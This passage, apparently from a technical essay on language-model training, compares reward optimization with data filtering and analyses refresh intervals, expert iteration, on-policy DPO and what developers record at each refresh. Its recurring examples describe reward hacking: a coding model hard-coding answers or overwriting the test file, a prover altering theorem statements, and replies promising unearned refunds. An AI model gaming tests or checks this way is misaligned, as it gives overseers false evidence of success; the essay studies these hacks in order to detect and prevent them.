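If the answer to the first question is yes, the scorer only has to be right about the recorded behaviours, which people can check in advance. Whether a behaviour appears "often enough" depends on how much more common it must become and how many examples would remain. In a dataset of 1,000 records, a behaviour that appears in 20% of them has 200 examples and must become five times as common to make up the whole target. One that appears in 0.2% has two examples and must become 500 times as common. If people can write more examples, adding a hundred may take less work than building a scorer that withstands reward optimization.

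The second question is harder because nobody can test a scorer on every possible output. A developer can ask several people, and another model, to try to get full marks without doing the task. If any of them succeeds, the scorer isn't ready, but it may still have a loophole even if they all fail. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* argues that a KL penalty is important for learned reward models, which are reliable only near their training data, but unnecessary for direct checks of correctness and length. Omitting the penalty is reasonable when the check compares a final answer with a known one, but running a test suite is also a direct check, and a program can pass it by overwriting the test file.

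The answer to the third question determines how to run the training. If nobody can look at new outputs until the run is over, any mistake in answering the second question can grow throughout the run.

### Two contrasting cases

Suppose a bank has 10,000 replies that its staff wrote to customers, 3,000 of which reviewers marked as good, and a model that predicts customer satisfaction. Fifty of the replies promise refunds that the bank doesn't owe, and these get the highest predicted scores. If the bank kept the 500 replies with the highest scores, false promises would make up 10% of the training data. If it kept the 3,000 that reviewers marked as good, they would make up 1.7% even if reviewers had marked all 50 as good, and a search for the word "refund" would find most of those. Reward optimization against the satisfaction score could teach the model to promise a refund in nearly every reply,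 or to please customers in some way that no employee has tried. The bank already has thousands of good examples, so it should filter the dataset and not use reward optimization.

Suppose a developer has 500 theorems without recorded proofs, and a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Reweighting can't help, because the dataset has no proofs to weight. If the starting model proves each theorem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts per theorem will yield proofs of about 31 theorems, and training on these may make others reachable. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the 32,000 attempts across all 500 theorems have about a 3% chance of producing even one proof. The developer would then need to start with easier theorems or some proofs written by people. The developer must also ensure that the model can't change a theorem's statement or add an assumption, since the checker would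 accept a valid proof of a different statement.

Many projects fall between these cases and use both methods. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) trains vision-language models on both their own attempts and solutions from an expert model. It keeps an expert solution only if the final answer is correct. It takes failed examples from the attempts of the model being trained, because these better reflect the mistakes that model currently makes.

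### How often to refresh the data

Developers also choose how often to draw new samples. Wang and colleagues studied an algorithm called RE(S), which takes S gradient steps between draws, so it ranges from fully on-policy training at S = 1 to training on a fixed dataset.

Each stage of RE(S) fits the policy to its own starting version, reweighted by reward. If S is large enough for the policy to reach that target every time, then after n stages

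π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) r(y)^n.

In the coding case, hard-coded answers would overtake correct solutions at stage 43, and overwriting the test file would become the most common behaviour at stage 104. This is slower than with exponential weights at β = 0.1, but the final behaviour is the same.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed S, the policy converges to the behaviour with the highest average reward as the number of refreshes grows without limit. Whatever the value of S, the shortfall from the best possible reward eventually falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps. A larger S can delay the point at which this rate begins. Until then, each refresh reduces the shortfall by at least a constant factor, and the number of refreshes needed to reach the 1/T rate grows only with the logarithm of S.

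Refreshing less often changes how long a run takes to reach the top-scoring behaviour, but not which behaviour it reaches. If the run goes on long enough, a developer can't prevent a hack by refreshing every 1,000 steps instead of every step.

#### When older samples speed up learning

Wang and colleagues also found a case where a large S is much faster. Suppose there are K behaviours and the best one starts with a small probability x. Training with S = 1 first moves probability to the second-best behaviour, which is far more common, making the best one even rarer. The number of steps needed to recover grows at least as fast as x^(−(K−1)). With S proportional to 1/x, the number of steps grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x), because each completed stage raises the odds of the best behaviour however rare it is.

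The four kinds of program in the coding case fit this description, and the rare best behaviour is overwriting the test file. If the starting rate of that behaviour fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the bound for S = 1 would grow a thousandfold, while the bound for the larger S would grow about thirteenfold. Using older samples, which Wang and colleagues describe as beneficial, would here lead the model to the hack faster.

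The proofs assume a single choice among separate behaviours, each with its own softmax score. Every behaviour must have a positive average reward and a nonzero starting probability, and one must be strictly best. A pass-or-fail reward breaks these conditions because failures score 0 and all correct answers tie. The proofs also assume unlimited samples. A real batch of 1,000 programs would probably not contain the overwrite, and more steps on that batch would not directly raise the overwrite's rate. However, RE(S) draws more samples per refresh as S grows. If each gradient step uses N samples and S is 1/x, a stage contains about N examples of the rare behaviour.

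The experiments are small simulations that follow the theory closely. With 100 actions and a starting policy that already chose the best one 90% of the time, the curves for different values of S mostly overlapped. With a weaker start and a larger learning rate, runs with a larger S fell behind and later caught up. In the test where the best action was rare, the top two rewards were 1 and 0.7, and the starting policy chose the best action 1% of the time with 10 actions or 0.1% of the time with 100. With S = 1, the shortfall stayed at 0.3 for a long time because the policy had settled on the second-best action, while with S = 512 it came close to zero. Wang and colleagues did not test a language model, and they leave open which results hold in realistic training.

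### Repeated filtering, or expert iteration

Several well-known methods for language models refresh their data only occasionally. Wang and colleagues give three examples. STaR trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer, RAFT keeps the outputs with the highest rewards, and ReST-EM uses pass-or-fail feedback. Each round runs on ordinary fine-tuning software, so it looks like supervised learning.

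The general method is *expert iteration*, which *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) traces to work by Anthony and colleagues in 2017. An "apprentice" policy proposes actions, an "expert" procedure uses extra computation to find better ones, and the apprentice is trained to imitate the expert's choices. In the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the expert was a tree search. For a language model, the expert can be as simple as sampling many answers and keeping the best.

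In the coding case, suppose a developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of the programs in each round, trains the policy to match them exactly, and samples again. If the batches are large enough to contain every behaviour in proportion, the policy changes as follows:

| Round | Correct | Hard-coded | Overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
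| 3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each round can make a behaviour at most ten times as common, so four rounds can make it up to 10⁴ times as common. That is enough to take overwriting from one in 10,000 programs to all of them. In general, if each round allows growth by a factor of c, n rounds allow growth by a factor of cⁿ. Filtering the original 1,000 records repeatedly would never produce an overwrite.

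The developer could instead use a fixed pass mark and keep every program that scores at least 0.9. Round 1 would then give about 91% correct solutions, 9% hard-coded answers and 0.05% overwrites. In round 2 every program would pass, so these shares would stay the same. A fixed pass mark therefore limits how far small differences in score can shift the policy, whereas ranking applies those differences again with each new batch. With a pass mark, later rounds help mainly through harder tasks that the model could not solve before.

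Two papers show the difficulties of running such a loop in practice. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) applies expert iteration to formal proofs. Training on every successful proof step soon stops helping and makes the model repeat a narrow set of moves, so the system filters the successful steps and retrains the whole model when progress stalls. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that stores accepted solutions in its memory instead of its parameters. Tree search in a game provably improves on the apprentice, but AutoFyn's verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The report therefore uses later verified performance to judge whether a round was an improvement.

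Data from old rounds can also stay in the training mix. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) picks the best of 100 candidates in a search on 1,000 new problems per round, and gives data from j rounds earlier a weight of 0.8^j. Over a long run with rounds of equal size, the newest data would have 20% of the total weight. Hacked examples added ten rounds ago would still have 11% of their original weight, so fixing the scorer doesn't remove the hacked examples already in the data.

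Expert iteration can reach the same behaviours as a policy gradient and be more stable. *HexIt* (2026), which trains a policy to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks, compared the two in a small test with three rounds of 1,024 episodes. Its policy improves when it copies accepted episodes, but every policy-gradient update in the test made the policy worse. PPO and GRPO collapsed without safeguards, and they still lost at least a third of their successes with safeguards that stopped each round after 20 of the planned 1,000 steps. All the runs began from the same policy, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Policy gradients may be less stable because they also make poor samples less likely, which becomes risky once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the batch. Copying uses only positive weights.

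### How new preference data improve coverage

Fresh samples can also make learning more efficient, because they contain more of the behaviours the target policy favours. Suppose the target policy gives good answers 90% of the time and the starting policy 1% of the time. A first batch of 1,000 answers from the starting policy has about 10 good ones. If training on that batch raises the rate to 20%, the next 1,000 answers include about 200 good ones, and the coverage coefficient for good answers falls from 90 to 4.5.

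In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this idea for DPO. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO fits a new policy to these preferences. The KL penalty is always measured against the original model, so the target stays the same.

Let C be the coverage of the target at the start, ε the allowed error in the policy's parameters, and R a limit on how far the target's parameters are from the original model's. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, learning from the original model's answers alone can require

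C/ε² samples,

while refreshing the samples requires the larger of

R²/ε² and C log(R/ε).

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to one million and about 39,000 samples. The figures illustrate the scaling and don't predict how many samples a real run would need. Both methods still need a first batch of about C samples, because a model can't learn about good answers it almost never writes. Kim and colleagues suggest drawing larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

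The theorem assumes that the policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of known features, that this form can represent the target, and that the judge's choices follow the true rewards exactly. If the judge is wrong, the policy will converge to the judge's preferences instead. If the target contains a hack, covering the target better does not remove it.

They also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features as widely as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the initial coverage is. Such a distribution would be hard to build for free text because it requires a separate calculation for every prompt, but the result shows that well-chosen fixed data can partly replace exploration.

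#### Tests on language models

The most direct test used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. One version trained on new pairs of summaries in each of five rounds. The other made five passes over the pairs from the first round, so both began with the same data. The version with new pairs made large gains in win rate and reward, while the other levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. Similarly, the earlier paper *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that sample from the current policy, or lower the probability of some answers, did better than offline and maximum-likelihood methods.

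In general conversation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three rounds of refreshed DPO raised the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%, giving about 70% of that improvement. After a single round, refreshed DPO scored 39.8%, still below the fixed-data result.

Kim and colleagues also explain how refreshing can go too far. The REBEL method computes its KL penalty relative to the previous round's policy, so its rounds compound like those of the idealized loop, and eventually only the top-scoring answer remains. In their test, REBEL's score peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5, while a version that corrects for the compounding rose to 44.1%. The theory is more convincing than this test, because the differences are small and REBEL's penalty setting also changed between rounds.

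### Refreshing every step or every 50 steps

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* shortens a model's reasoning by training it on its own correct solutions of no more than 3,500 tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the average length on five mathematics benchmarks from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens, while accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

To find out how much the fresh samples mattered, the researchers built a version that refreshed less often:

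1. Draw eight answers per question, for as many questions as the main method uses in 50 steps.
2. Keep the correct answers within the length limit.
3. Train on this frozen set for one pass.
4. Repeat with the updated model, for seven rounds in all.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the main method quickly shortened the model's answers and kept its accuracy. The version with frozen sets shortened answers only a little and lost substantial accuracy. The researchers conclude that fresh data are the main reason the method works.

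This version, sometimes described as off-policy, doesn't use a single fixed dataset, since the model rewrote the data six times after the first round. The comparison is therefore between refreshing the data at every step and refreshing it about every 50 steps. It covers only one model and one benchmark, and it doesn't show how well a carefully chosen permanent dataset would work. The result also seems to conflict with RE(S), where a larger S can be harmless or even helpful. The simulated policies in that work had a separate score for every action and unlimited samples. A language model has neither, so a developer should test several refresh intervals instead of relying on the theory.

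Two other findings show that keeping training on-policy depends on more than the refresh interval. Sampling at temperatures below 1.0, which favours likely tokens, made answers too short and reduced accuracy, while temperatures above 1.0 made training unstable. In both cases, the samples no longer come from the policy being trained. Dividing each answer's loss by its length also led to collapse after about 250 steps. This division implicitly reweights tokens, so each token in a 500-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 2,000-token answer.

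### Conservative training before a reward

A common way to combine the methods is to train on fixed data first, keeping the model close to a reference model, and then optimize a reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this cautious start makes reward hacking more likely, although it would be expected to reduce it.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β is meant to keep the policy closer to its reference model. They then optimized each version on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models trained on general conversations as the reward. They defined the "Goodhart gap" as the reward score divided by its starting value, minus true accuracy divided by its starting value, and added up the gap over training wherever it was positive.

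| β in DPO | Accumulated damage | Reward model disagreement | Distance from the reward models' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | not stated |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a large β makes the policy less varied, that this leads it to answers on which the reward models disagree, and that training exploits the disagreement. Their paper is inconsistent about where those answers lie. The measurements and the discussion of them place the most conservative policy closest to the reward models' training data, but the introduction, the conclusion and the caption of the mechanism diagram place it further away. The measurements should take precedence, and they rule out the explanation that conservative training drove the answers away from that data.

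The rest of the mechanism has little support either. Entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and the most conservative policy became slightly more varied during reward optimization. The theoretical argument is that a larger β reduces entropy, but the result derived in the appendix is the opposite. Disagreement among the reward models barely rose between the two larger values of β, while the damage more than tripled.

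The main result also has problems. The penalty during reward optimization increased with β too, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. Three settings will fall into perfect increasing order by chance one time in six. The damage measure is also unstable when accuracy starts near zero. At the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which is what the formula gives if measured accuracy starts at zero and later reaches 36%. A negative gap means accuracy improved more than the reward score, relative to their starting values, but Sahoo and colleagues interpreted it as the reward overestimating performance.

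The experiment therefore doesn't establish that conservative training causes later hacking. Developers still have reason to test the switch from one method to the other, because staying close to a reference model in the first stage doesn't guarantee anything about what a different reward will favour in the second. The evidence for cleaning the first dataset is stronger, since removing recorded hacks almost eliminated later hacking in the Countdown experiments. HyPO also combines the two methods without rewarding new behaviours, because it uses fresh samples only to measure drift.

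### What to record at each refresh

A refresh is a natural point for inspection because training hasn't yet used the new batch. A run of 1,000 steps has 1,000 refreshes with S = 1, which is too many for people to handle, but only 20 with S = 50. A longer interval gives people time to read the data, though it may reduce performance somewhat, as the mathematics experiment suggests.

At each refresh, a developer should record three things about every kind of behaviour in the batch:

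- **Whether it is new since the last round.** Classify outputs by what they do, such as which files they change, and compare them with a running list of every kind seen so far, including those in the original dataset.
- **Its reward.** Note the score that training will use and, for a sample of outputs, the result of a stricter check or a person's judgement.
- **Its share of the update.** Add up the weights on that kind and divide by the total for the batch. If some coefficients are negative, use their sizes without the sign.

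A behaviour's share of the update can be very different from its share of the samples. In the earlier group of eight programs, with one overwrite and seven correct solutions, the overwrite is an eighth of the samples but accounts for half of the total coefficient size under GRPO. In the loop that keeps the top tenth, batches of 10,000 programs would contain about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 overwrites in successive rounds, and these would make up 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the update. A developer who flagged any new kind of behaviour with an above-average reward could stop the loop at the first of these batches. One who waited for overwriting to reach 5% of the samples would notice it only in the fourth, when it already made up the whole update.

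The records should also include the version of the scorer, the prompts and sampling settings, and a copy of the policy saved before the update, so the developer can go back to it if a new behaviour turns out to be a hack. Sahoo and colleagues recommend tracking the gap between the reward and true performance throughout a run, along with the variety of responses, and repeating the run with at least three random seeds. The developer should also note how many outputs someone classified, because the next round may multiply a behaviour that was too rare to appear among them.
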